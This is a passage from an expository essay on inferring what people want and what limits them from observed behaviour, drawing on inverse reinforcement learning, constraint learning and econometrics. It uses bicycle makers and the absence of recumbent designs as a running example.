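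This is good evidence that the sensible account is complicated, but the behaviour is complicated too. If people's behaviour comes from pursuing goals with limited skill, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain something like the sensible account. The absurd accounts would then be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann treat small differences in length as negligible, but under the usual weighting each extra bit halves an explanation's starting probability, so an explanation 20 bits longer would start out about a million times less likely. Simplicity seems less likely to rule out the reversed account, because a program that minimises losses need not be longer than one that maximises gains.

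Scientists can often ignore this sort of ambiguity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, points out that if two theories make exactly the same predictions, anyone who only wants predictions can use either. But someone who wants to give people what they want has to choose between them. A manufacturer could forecast next year's sales of upright bicycles equally well by assuming that riders love comfort or that they hate it and choose badly, but the two assumptions would lead it to design very different bicycles.

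### Assumptions that people share

People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a small set would let an observer infer the rest from data. Their result rules out learning goals from behaviour alone, but it leaves open whether adding modest assumptions about makers would be enough.

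Seeing how someone makes a decision may help identify the goal behind it. Suppose Alice has a strong hand in a poker game, and Bob is betting confidently. She might call his bet because she wants his money and the odds favour her. She might also call because she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence makes her think he has the better cards. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer who could see whether Alice was calculating odds or studying Bob could tell which goal she had, provided the observer understood what these processes meant.

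Makers sometimes leave similar evidence of how they reached a decision. Mochet wrote to the UCI in 1932 to ask whether his recumbent complied with its rules, which suggests that he would have taken a refusal seriously. A catalogue of bicycles contains no such evidence. To use the letter, an observer must be able to read it and assume that Mochet was sincere.

How much an observer can learn depends on how much they assume. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent that is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, they can generally learn only its favourite action in each situation. This limit would be serious for missing designs, because the observer would know which design makers favoured but not how they ranked the others. If the observer makes the stronger assumption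 that makers choose worse options less often in a regular way, as in the logistic model, they can estimate roughly how unpopular a design is from how often makers produce it.

With a sufficiently structured model of choice, an observer can estimate preferences and habits together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing repeated games. Its model includes preferences over outcomes, a tendency to repeat earlier moves, short-sighted planning and occasional lapses. A similar model could in principle separate makers' habit of repeating familiar designs from their preference for them. However, the accuracy of the estimates depends on the assumed rule that links preferences to choices. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work that found a wrong rule can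 lead to badly wrong conclusions about goals.

Schwarzer and colleagues avoid choosing a rule by training a system on examples of behaviour whose goals are already known. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the system inferred goals about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when they were very poor. For designs, the examples might come from competitions with published judging criteria. But the method assumes that new behaviour relates to goals in the same way as in the training examples, and a builder trying to win a prize may not behave like a manufacturer trying to sell bicycles. It also replaces the rule with another kind of outside knowledge, since the goals in the training examples must be known from something other than the behaviour.

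An observer who cannot settle on one explanation may still be able to make a reasonable decision. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) recommends the action whose worst loss, across all the explanations that fit, is smallest. Suppose an official wants more makers to produce the missing design and can afford either the 2-unit subsidy or a campaign that opens the option to everyone. If m is 1, the design appears with probability 0.010 under the campaign and 0.069 under the subsidy, so choosing the campaign loses about 0.06. If m is 0.02, the probabilities are 0.50 under the campaign and 0.018 under the subsidy, so choosing the subsidy loses about 0.48. By this standard, the official should choose the campaign because its worst loss is smaller, even without knowing why the design is missing.

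## What do theorems on learning rewards and constraints add?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how people pursue their goals. Machine learning researchers usually assume that the person chooses well by a known rule, and they have worked out what behaviour can then reveal. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, defines *inverse reinforcement learning* as inferring a reward from expert behaviour. An "expert" here is anyone whose choices follow the assumed rule. The expert moves between situations, and each action earns a reward and affects which situation comes next. The expert's *dynamics* are the odds of each next situation. A maker's dynamics describe what the maker's tools, skills and materials can bring about. The maker wants the largest total reward, and a reward one period later counts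 for only a fraction γ as much.

### Rewards that one maker's behaviour cannot tell apart

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes to a reward function that leave behaviour the same. One such change, *potential shaping*, gives every situation a number Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from situation s to situation s′. Suppose γ, the yearly discount factor, is 0.95, and Φ is 100 for a builder who owns a prototype and 0 for one who doesn't. The builder gets an extra 95 for finishing a prototype, loses 5 for each later year of owning it, and loses 100 on scrapping it. Someone who scraps it after a year gains 95 and then loses 100, which is worth 95 when discounted by a year, so the extras cancel. They also cancel on every other schedule, so this builder acts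 exactly like one who doesn't care about prototypes.

Behaviour also stays the same if reward is shifted between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Outcomes that no action can produce don't enter any average, so their rewards can take any value without affecting behaviour. Makers who would love a perpetual-motion bicycle therefore act like makers who would hate one, provided they know that nobody can build it. The absence of a physically impossible design doesn't show whether people want it, although failed attempts to build it might.

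Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much freedom remains. They assume that the maker has a slight taste for variety, of strength λ, which makes better actions more likely but never certain, as in the logistic model. They prove that the observer can give the situations any values v at all, and that exactly one reward function then produces the behaviour:

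r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next situation)

Here π(a|s) is the chance that the maker takes action a in situation s. With 20 situations and 5 actions, there are 100 rewards to find. The chances in each situation add up to 1, so the maker's behaviour gives only 80 independent numbers. This leaves 20 degrees of freedom in the rewards, one for each situation.

The formula is also hard to apply to a missing design, because it uses the logarithm of how often the maker takes an action, and the theorem requires every action to have a nonzero probability. If a design never appears in 5,000 independent choices, the observer can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 0.06%. With λ = 1, the design's value to makers, including later consequences, is then at least 6.7 units lower than that of a design they choose half the time. The data put no upper limit on this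 difference, and even the lower limit assumes that makers could have produced the design.

### Makers with the same aims and different means

Observing a second expert can remove most of this freedom. Cao and colleagues prove that the behavior of two experts with the same reward function can determine that function up to a constant if the experts discount the future differently or face sufficiently different dynamics. The constant doesn't change how the options rank because it adds the same amount to each.

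Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition. Let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be tables of the odds that action a leads from each situation to each other one, for experts 1 and 2. Let I be the identity matrix and |S| the number of situations. For each action, write the matrices I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side, then stack the results for all actions. Two experts fix the reward up to a constant if and only if

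rank of the stacked matrix = 2|S| − 1

Both experts have the same reward, so the observer can set the two versions of Cao and colleagues' formula equal for every situation and action. The resulting equations have 2|S| unknown values, |S| for each expert. The rank is the number of independent equations. The condition holds when these equations leave only one number free, which is the unavoidable constant.

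For makers, this means they want the same things but the same action affects their futures differently. Suppose a framebuilder who cannot yet weld aluminium chooses it over steel 73% of the time. With λ = 1, aluminium is worth 1 unit more to her, but she may like the frame itself or want to learn to weld aluminium. Another builder with the same aims sends his welding out, so his choice does not affect what he can do later. If he chooses aluminium 57% of the time, the frame itself accounts for 0.3 units and learning to weld accounts for the other 0.7. If their situations differ only in the ability to weld aluminium, this pair satisfies the rank condition.

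Real comparisons rarely fit the theorem so well. It requires two groups of experts who want the same things from a bicycle but have different means. The Netherlands has many recumbents, and its flat roads and cycle paths may give Dutch cyclists different means from cyclists elsewhere. But the observer can't assume that both groups want the same things, because a difference in taste is one of the explanations being tested.

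The observer must also know how much each maker discounts the future, because a reward function can be the only one that fits the behaviour under the assumed discount factors and still be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried a grid of discount factors for two experts in a toy problem. For every pair, exactly one reward function, up to a constant, reproduced the behaviour, but about 40% of these functions generalised badly to new tasks.

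Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if some part of the situation, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including what the experts do. A maker may hate rain, but if nothing the maker does affects the rain, the dislike never shows in the maker's choices. This ambiguity matters little for missing designs, because the dislike changes the reward of every design by the same amount on a rainy day and leaves their ranking unchanged.

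Limited data are a more serious problem. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) construct two experts who satisfy the rank condition but whose actions hardly affect what happens next. The opposite of the true reward explains both experts almost perfectly, yet following it in a third environment would give very bad results. The makers' means must therefore differ enough to visibly change what they do. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this difference by the angles between the sets of reward changes that leave each expert's behaviour unchanged, and prove a guarantee for two experts whose dynamics differ enough.

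### Learning what is off limits

So far we have assumed that the maker could take any action. *Constraint learning* infers what an expert was not allowed to do from what it did. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this on a grid where the goal is to take the shortest path. The learner first plans without any constraints and gets a direct path. The expert took a detour, so the learner marks as forbidden the part of the direct path that the expert avoided. It then plans again, marks any new shortcut that the expert did not take, and repeats until its path matches the expert's.

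Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the rule behind this procedure in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If an action would have earned more reward than the expert's choices, yet the expert never takes it, the action must break a constraint, since otherwise the expert could have done better. If the action would not have earned more reward, the learner does not mark it as forbidden.

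Suppose an upright bicycle earns its maker 100 francs, a recumbent would earn 130 and a bicycle with square wheels would lose 50. If makers build only uprights, the learner marks the recumbent as forbidden and leaves the square-wheeled bicycle unmarked. The rules might also forbid square wheels, but nobody would build them anyway, so their absence isn't evidence of a rule.

The same point appears in the equations of *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026). Each limit has a multiplier, which is roughly what the demonstrator would gain if the limit were slightly looser. The multiplier is zero unless the behaviour is exactly at the limit. A builder who puts the crank 3 cm ahead of the saddle is not held back by a 10 cm limit, so that bicycle gives no information about it. If many builders stopped at exactly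 10 cm, that would suggest a limit there.

Constraint learning therefore depends heavily on knowing what a missing design would have earned. Liu and colleagues explain that different combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour, so most methods take the reward as given. In the model of makers' decisions, this means assuming that the observer knows b − c and has to find only m. If the learner thinks a recumbent would earn 130 francs, but riders dislike it and would pay much less, the learner will mistake their dislike for a ban.

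Even when a learner correctly marks a behaviour as constrained, the mark does not identify the kind of obstacle. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines constraints as behaviours that are "expressly forbidden or infeasible", which puts a federation's rule and a law of physics in the same category. The learner can tell them apart only if it already knows what is physically possible.

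### How far into a forbidden region a learner can see

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, ask which forbidden regions a learner can identify with certainty. Their learner knows what the demonstrator wants to minimise, such as path length, and which movements are possible. Any possible path that does better on that measure than the demonstrated one must break a hidden rule. The learner generates many such paths, then looks for forbidden regions that block them all without blocking any demonstration.

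In one example, the forbidden region is a U shape on a grid of 25 cells, so there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible forbidden sets. Four demonstrations alone reduce these to 256, and adding the lower-cost paths reduces them to 3. No further demonstrations could distinguish these three, because every lower-cost path through one of the two uncertain cells also passes through the other.

Chou and colleagues prove that the learner can be certain a state is forbidden only if it lies in a shell at the edge of the forbidden region, no thicker than the distance the demonstrator can move in one step. If movement is continuous, the learner can be certain only about the boundary. Any path into the interior must first cross the shell, so a ban on the shell alone would explain why nobody took that path. The learner may be unable to identify all of the shell. For example, a demonstrator who minimises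 distance reveals nothing about what is forbidden by walking in a straight line, since no shorter path exists.

The same limit would apply to builders who change their designs gradually. Suppose they move the crank forward by at most 2 cm per model and all stop at 10 cm, even though moving it further would benefit them. The learner can conclude that something blocks the range from 10 to 12 cm. It has no evidence about 30 cm, which builders could reach only by passing through the blocked range. If builders could jump straight to any design, the theorem's limit would not apply, but the learner would still need to know that each missing design would have benefited them.

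*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) shows that a learner that knows the general shape of a forbidden region may be able to extend what it learned about the shell to the interior. For example, if rules always take the form "no more than x cm", a ban at 11 cm implies a ban at 30 cm. But this inference relies on outside knowledge about how people write rules.

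It is easier to learn that something is allowed than that it is forbidden. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) notes that a learner can always find out that a safe state is safe, because some optimal demonstration passes through it. Designs come with no such guarantee, since a permitted design may never be anyone's best choice. But a single example is enough to show that a design is permitted, as Faure's ride was enough to show that recumbents could be fast.

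### States from which failure is inevitable

Even a perfect constraint learner may recover something other than the rule. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver who crosses a forest without hitting any trees. The rule covers only the places where trees stand, called the *failure set*. But a car moving fast towards a tree may be unable to avoid it even from some distance away. The *backward reachable tube* is the set of all states from which failure is inevitable. It contains the failure set and depends on how well the car can brake and steer.

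Suppose a car can brake but not steer. At 20 metres per second, it needs 25 metres to stop if it can slow by 8 metres per second every second. With brakes half as strong, it needs 50 metres. A safe driver of the car with weaker brakes never heads for a tree at that speed from 40 metres away, even though the ground there is clear. Someone who saw only safe drives could conclude that a rule forbids driving that fast so close to the tree.

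Qadri and colleagues prove that a driver told to avoid the failure set and a driver told to avoid the whole tube have the same best policies. Entering the tube leads to failure, so a driver who avoids failure also stays out of the tube. The tube contains the failure set, so a driver who avoids the tube also avoids failure. Safe demonstrations therefore cannot show which instruction the driver had.

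Their theorem shows that an ideal constraint learner recovers the tube. The learner first plans without any constraint, then looks for the function that best separates the states it visits from those the expert visits. The proof assumes that the learner solves both problems exactly, that it can represent any function of the state, and that both learner and expert value variety enough to visit every state open to them. The unconstrained learner therefore visits every state and the expert visits every state outside the tube, so the states that only the learner visits are exactly the tube.

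No real driver visits every safe state, but Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrations from many tasks can together cover the safe states, as long as the tasks share the same dynamics and constraint. Even then, the equivalence need not hold exactly, because the tube includes states from which failure is certain only under the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind. If the wind was milder during the demonstrations, a driver could have passed through some of these states and survived.

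The experiments used a simulated car that had to get around a circular obstacle. An agile version could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units in either direction, and a clumsy version by up to 0.7. Qadri and colleagues trained experts that knew where the obstacle was, collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and ran an existing constraint-learning method on each car's data. They then compared the learned regions with the true tubes, which they calculated numerically. The regions resembled the tubes, and the clumsy car's was larger although the obstacle was the same. The agile car's tube was close to the obstacle itself, which may explain why earlier work with agile systems seemed to recover the true constraint. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors in the learned regions to parts of the space that the demonstrations covered poorly. The results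 are good support for the theorem in a simple system, but they don't show how well it holds in complicated ones.

A learned region can also mislead when applied to a different car. Qadri and colleagues argue this case by case, without experiments. A region learned from a very agile car transfers well, because it is nearly the true failure set, and a clumsier car's safety margin can be computed from it. A region learned from a clumsy car makes an agile one too cautious. A region learned from a moderately agile car also makes a clumsy one too cautious, because the clumsy car's margin is added to a region that already includes one.

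They suggest collecting demonstrations under varied dynamics, learning a forbidden region from each, and keeping only the states that lie in every region. This overlap should approximate the failure set, but they leave the idea for future work. Its success would depend on which cars provide the demonstrations. If the cars differ only in overall agility, their tubes are nested and the overlap is just the tube of the most agile car, so adding less agile cars would not help. Cars with different strengths, such as good brakes and good steering, could give an overlap smaller than either tube.

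For makers, the equivalent of a crash might be bankruptcy. Suppose the moulds for a one-piece carbon frame cost 300,000 euros and bring in no sales for three years. A workshop with 200,000 euros and no credit would go bankrupt if it tried, so no such workshop tries. A learner that watched only small workshops could conclude that something forbids carbon frames, even though a firm with 500,000 euros could make them without going bankrupt. The constraint it learned would partly reflect the workshops' finances. If rich firms also avoid the frames, lack of money becomes a less likely explanation, but the reason could still be a ban, a technical failure or a lack of demand.

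### Penalties and hard limits

A learner can represent avoidance as a hard limit, which rules an option out completely, or as a penalty, which makes the option less attractive. Within one environment, the two may be indistinguishable. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proves that if the learner can set arbitrarily large penalties, learning a constraint is a case of learning a reward. The paper's simpler method performed as well as or better than earlier constraint learners on simulated control tasks.

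Yue and colleagues compare learned penalties with hard limits when circumstances change. Penalties take less data to learn. The bound on the number of samples is smaller by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. But a penalty learned in one setting can be too small in another. Suppose an expert avoids a forbidden path with a reward of 2 and takes an allowed path with a reward of 1. A penalty of 1.2 explains this choice, because it reduces the forbidden path's value to 0.8. If the rewards change to 2.2 and 0.8, the forbidden path is worth 1.0 after the penalty, so the learner takes it, whereas a hard limit would still rule it out.

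They found the same pattern in four small grid worlds. After they raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and made movement less predictable, learners using penalties entered forbidden cells, while those using hard limits stayed out. But the constraints in these grids were hard limits, so the test shows the danger of treating a hard limit as a penalty and doesn't cover the opposite mistake.

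The reverse mistake, treating a penalty as a hard limit, matters just as much for missing designs. If makers avoid a frame because it costs 100 francs too much, a learner that records a hard limit will predict that no subsidy could bring it to market. High cost and dislike are better modelled as penalties, and physical impossibility as a hard limit. A rule could be either, depending on how people enforce it. Disqualification is close to a hard limit for a racer who cares only about official results, while a small fine is a penalty that a rich team might pay.

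The boundary between the two is not always sharp. *CSPO* (2026) explains that a smooth penalty, such as one that grows with the square of the violation, typically matches a hard limit exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. Some penalties with a sharp corner at the limit can match it at a finite weight. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) uses such penalties because noisy demonstrations may seem to cross a limit that the demonstrator meant to respect. In three simulated systems, its method estimated the demonstrator's goals better than traditional ways of relaxing the limits. Catalogues of designs contain similar noise. For example, a mismeasured bicycle may appear to break a rule, and a learner that treated every rule as absolute would then wrongly discard that rule.

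## How do hidden options and unsold products mislead inferences about preference?

Most constraint learners need to know in advance what a missing design would have earned its maker. For a commercial product, that depends mainly on what buyers want, and the obvious evidence of that is what they already buy. But sellers offer only what they expect to be profitable, and buyers choose only among the offered products they notice. An observer can therefore wrongly conclude that buyers don't want a product when they never had the chance to choose it.

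### Choices from an unknown list

Economists use the principle of *revealed preference* to infer that a person who chooses one option prefers it to the others that were available. To apply it, they need to know the person's *choice set*, the available options that the person noticed. As Barseghyan and colleagues point out, if a rider could have bought any bicycle in the catalogue, buying an upright reveals that the rider prefers it to all the rest. A purchase by a rider who had only one option reveals no preference.

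Most choices fall in between. Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that everyone has at least a certain number of options. Suppose five bicycles are on the market. If each buyer could choose from at least four, every buyer took either their favourite or their second favourite. If each could choose from at least two, the observer learns only that no buyer took their least favourite. Under either assumption, a bicycle that nobody buys could still be every buyer's favourite, because it could be missing from every buyer's choice set.

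Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to car insurance, where households choose a deductible (the part of a claim they pay themselves). Some earlier estimates of risk aversion had seemed implausibly high. Once their model allowed for limited choice sets, low risk aversion was enough to explain the data, and at least a quarter of households were effectively indifferent to risk. The model can explain the households' choices only if more than three in four chose from a limited list. The data do not show which deductibles each household considered, so this conclusion depends on the model's assumptions about how people weigh risks. Still, it suggests that some preferences look odd because researchers made wrong assumptions about people's options.

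Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study how badly a robot that learns what people want by watching them can be misled by wrong assumptions about which options they chose from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps the shopper from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

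A mistake about which options were available can even reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a rider wants the lightest bicycle she can get, and she buys a 15 kg one because the shop's only other bicycle weighs 18 kg. An observer who thinks she chose among bicycles of 9, 12 and 15 kg will conclude that she prefers heavy bicycles. If the observer's list had also included the 18 kg bicycle, the mistake would have been milder, because she passed up a heavier option.

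Freedman and colleagues simulated a person choosing a route across a grid containing lava, and a learner inferring from that choice how much the person disliked lava and long routes. They scored each error by how much worse it made the learner's own route. The average loss was about 2.06 when the learner's list included a better route that the person lacked and omitted some that the person had. It was 0.23 when the list contained all the person's routes plus extra ones, including a better one. The median loss was zero in both cases, so a few very large losses account for the high average.

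Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, because this makes the worst case rarer. In their simulations, adding imagined options helped slightly on average when the person's best option was actually available. This advice suits missing designs less well, because an observer who wrongly assumes that riders could have bought a recumbent will count each upright sold as a rejection of the recumbent.

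### When tastes affect the options

People's choice sets can also depend on their tastes. A bookshop stocks what its customers like, and an online shop recommends products similar to earlier purchases. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, show that this can mislead an observer about what people want, even one who knows exactly what each person could choose. *Confounding* means that a hidden common cause makes one influence look like another. Here the hidden cause is taste, which affects both the choice set and the choice.

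In their example, a quarter of the population are cat people and three quarters are dog people. Cat people choose a dog a quarter of the time and dog people three quarters of the time, whether or not a fish is also on offer. But dog people see the fish three times out of four, and cat people only once in four. As a result, 70% of the people who see the fish choose a dog, compared with 50% of those who don't. An observer who cannot tell the two kinds of people apart would wrongly conclude that the fish makes dogs more attractive. The figures differ because 90% of the people who see the fish are dog people, compared with half of those who don't. If everyone saw the fish, or no one did, 62.5% of the population would choose a dog.

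Tomlinson and colleagues prove that this kind of confounding can produce any pattern of choices, even if every individual has fixed tastes and follows the standard logistic rule. So no pattern of choices can rule out confounding by itself.

Tomlinson and colleagues also looked for confounding in real data. Researchers had often used surveys of how San Franciscans travel to work and to the shops as evidence that the options on a list change one another's appeal. This effect was no longer statistically significant once the model included the travellers' characteristics, as one would expect if confounding had caused it, but it remained in data on hotel bookings. The hotel data also seemed to exaggerate how much people care about price, because the website had already picked out hotels that suited its users, who then often took the cheapest.

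One remedy is to weight each choice in inverse proportion to the probability that this kind of person would see this list. In the pet example, a cat person who saw the fish counts as 4 people, and a dog person who saw it counts as 1⅓. This restores the true mix of one to three, and the weighted share who choose a dog is 62.5%. The method works only if the observer knows what determined each person's list. The observer can instead include people's characteristics in the model of choice, which works if those characteristics capture the relevant differences in taste.

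Neither remedy helps with a design that nobody could choose. The probability of seeing it is zero, so there are no choices to reweight or to use in modeling its appeal.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, make this requirement explicit. Their subject is how developers learn what people want from a language model by asking them to compare pairs of responses. They treat the pair that a person sees like a treatment in a medical trial, and ask what the person would have chosen from a different pair. Three assumptions are enough to answer this from recorded choices:

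- *Consistency*: the recorded choice is the one the person would make if given those options.
- *Unconfoundedness*: nothing hidden affects both which options people see and which they prefer.
- *Positivity*: every combination of options has some chance of appearing.

An absent design violates positivity. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar offer a weaker version, which requires only that every combination of the features that matter to people has some chance of appearing. An observer could then predict demand for a new bicycle if others with the same posture, weight and price were already on sale. But a missing design often combines features that have never appeared together. The observer might estimate the appeal of reclining from rigid recumbents and the appeal of folding from folding uprights, then add the two to predict demand for a folding recumbent. The sum would be wrong if reclining changes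 how much people value folding.

Their experiments show how hard it is to predict preferences for rare combinations. They trained models on comparisons in which truthful responses also tended to follow instructions well, then tested them where the two qualities tended to conflict. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in the training data, the models predicted 64.5% of the choices correctly. When the correlation was 0.9, they predicted 57.8%, where guessing would give 50%. On new examples that resembled the training data, the same increase in correlation lowered accuracy only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the problem.

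In another experiment, one group of raters judged how helpful responses were and another judged how harmless they were, and each group saw only its own type of request. The models did little better than chance, at just under 55%, at predicting how either group would judge the other's requests. Mixing the requests improved the predictions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their three assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, since data from several settings may allow weaker ones. They mainly recommend deliberately collecting judgements on the missing combinations.

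For bicycles, this would mean building some folding recumbents and offering them to people. Laboratory researchers can assign options at random, but an observer of markets usually has to rely on variation in which options are available that arose for other reasons.

### Two instruments

An *instrument* is an observed factor that changes one cause, such as availability, without changing the others. Agarwal and Somaini (2025), in *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, work out which instruments an observer needs to separate preference from availability. In their model, each person takes their favourite among the options open to them, and the observer sees only what each person ends up with. The observer needs one instrument that affects only how much people like an option and another that affects only whether they can have it.

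Suppose a shop sells recumbents. The distance from a buyer's home affects how attractive the trip is, and the time since the last delivery affects whether any recumbents are left. If neither has anything to do with people's underlying tastes, the shares of people who buy one might look like this:

| Distance from the shop | Share who buy just after a delivery | Share who buy two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
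| 5 km | 12% | 8% |
| 10 km | 9% | 6.5% |

Just after a delivery, 3% of people can get a recumbent and would travel 5 km for it, but not 10 km. Two weeks later the figure is 1.5%. The other 1.5% are just as willing to travel, but the shop no longer has a recumbent for them. The observer can repeat this subtraction with smaller steps in distance and time to work out how many people have each combination of keenness and access. Agarwal and Somaini prove that the same reasoning works with many products. Their theorem puts few restrictions on tastes and holds even if the keenest people have the worst access.

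Without the change in stock, the observer would have only the first column of figures. Those figures would fit a case where 12% of people would travel 5 km, 9% would travel 10 km, and all of them find a recumbent. They would fit equally well if 24% and 18% would travel those distances and half of them find the shop sold out. Agarwal and Somaini prove that, in general, if nothing observed shifts availability, another combination of tastes and choice sets explains the same purchases equally well, however much the preference instrument varies. They conclude that both instruments are necessary unless the observer makes stronger assumptions.

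One such assumption is a specific theory of how choice sets arise, for example that people stay with a default product until something prompts them to look at the rest. Another is that people care only about a few listed characteristics and have no personal liking for particular products. Either may be reasonable in some markets, but the conclusion then depends on an assumption that the purchases alone may not be able to confirm.

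Agarwal and Somaini applied their method to kidney dialysis in California, using data on about 550 facilities and on patients who began treatment between 2015 and 2018. Their preference instrument was the distance from a patient's home to each facility. Patients usually go two or three times a week, so they care how far they travel, while a facility has little reason to care where they live. Their availability instrument was the facility's caseload on the day the patient began treatment, compared with its usual level.

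Facilities were less likely to take a new patient when their caseload was unusually high, and patients travelled further when nearby facilities were unusually full. This is fairly direct evidence that patients could not always go where they wanted. A preference for avoiding crowded facilities seems unlikely to explain the pattern. An unusually high caseload barely predicts the caseload a year later (the correlation is 0.06), so patients who expect to attend for a long time have little reason to care about it.

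In the full model, a patient's first-choice facility has only a 59.1% chance of accepting them. An observer who assumed that all patients could go anywhere would therefore misjudge the favourite facility of about four patients in ten, and would also conclude that the largest facilities are the most desirable, when some of them just have more room. The 59.1% figure is less certain than the evidence that facilities turn patients away, because it depends on assumptions about how hidden tastes and admission decisions are statistically distributed.

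Good instruments for designs are hard to find. A buyer's storage space might serve as a preference instrument for recumbents, which are awkward to carry upstairs. One customer's living arrangements should not affect what a shop stocks, although a whole town of upstairs flats might. For availability, Agarwal and Somaini suggest the time since a shop last restocked or a consumer's exposure to advertising. Advertising is doubtful because it can increase people's desire for a product as well as their awareness of it. The UCI's 1934 definition has a similar flaw as an instrument for availability. It removed recumbents from racers' options, but it also kept recumbents from winning famous races, which may have made them less attractive to other buyers.

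If we treat makers as the ones who choose, a subsidy could be the preference instrument, as in the earlier logistic example. A patent's expiry could be the availability instrument, because it lets other makers use the design. However, the added competition also reduces the profit each maker can expect.

Even with perfect instruments, the theorem covers only the range over which the instruments vary. If the shop never stocks a recumbent, all four figures in the table are zero, whether everybody wants one or nobody does.

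### What sellers' decisions reveal

Sellers' decisions provide another kind of evidence. *A User's Guide for Inference in Models Defined by Moment Inequalities* (Canay, Illanes and Velez, 2023) explains how to use them to estimate the fixed cost of offering a product, which does not depend on how many units the firm sells. The method assumes that each firm chooses its products to maximize its expected profit, so adding or dropping any one product should not raise that profit.

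Let R₁ be what the firm earns from all its products when it offers the one in question, before paying that product's fixed cost F. Let R₀ be what it earns from the others when it does not. The product's added profit is R₁ − R₀. If the product is on sale, dropping it would lose R₁ − R₀ and save F, so:

F ≤ R₁ − R₀

If the product is not on sale, adding it would bring in R₁ − R₀ and cost F, so:

F ≥ R₁ − R₀

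The added profit can be much smaller than the product itself would earn. Suppose a recumbent would earn a manufacturer 7 million euros before fixed costs, but 3 million of that would come from customers who would otherwise buy one of its uprights. The added profit is 4 million. If the manufacturer does not offer the recumbent, the fixed cost must be at least 4 million.

A missing product therefore gives a minimum for its fixed cost but no maximum. The cost could be 4.1 million, or it could be infinite because nobody can make the product. By the same inequality, a known fixed cost gives a maximum for the added profit but no minimum.

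Either inference requires already knowing one of the two quantities. Canay and colleagues estimate added profit from a model of supply and demand, and assume the model is as accurate for unsold products as for those on sale. This is plausible in their application, which covers about 30 drinks in hundreds of local markets around the time Coca-Cola bought Energy Brands. A drink missing from one city may be on sale in another, so there is evidence of how well it sells. The assumption is much harder to defend for a design that nobody has sold, because the observer would need to know how much people want it before learning anything about its cost.

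### Why products on sale are a misleading sample

Firms also know things about their costs that the observer doesn't. Ho and Rosen (2015), in *Partial Identification in Applied Research*, distinguish this private knowledge from surprises that firms could not have foreseen. Surprises tend to average out because they are as likely to affect launched products as rejected ones. Cost differences that firms know about don't average out, because firms launch the products they expect to have low costs.

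Suppose a firm could sell a recumbent in many countries, and doing so would add 4 million euros of profit in each, before fixed costs. The fixed cost is 3 million in half of the countries and 7 million in the other half, for reasons that only the firm knows, so the firm sells the recumbent only in the cheaper half. An observer who knows the added profit concludes that the average fixed cost is at most 4 million where the recumbent is on sale and at least 4 million where it is missing. If the observer also assumes that the two groups of countries have the same average cost, they will conclude that it is exactly 4 million, when the true average across all the countries is 5 million.

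Canay and colleagues credit Eizenberg's *Upstream Innovation and Product Variety in the U.S. Home PC Market* (2014) with a more cautious approach that limits how much the two groups can differ. Suppose the observer assumes that the average cost in each group is within 2 million of the overall average. The average cost where the recumbent is on sale is at most 4 million, so the overall average is at most 6 million. The average cost where it is missing is at least 4 million, so the overall average is at least 2 million. The range from 2 to 6 million contains the true figure of 5 million.

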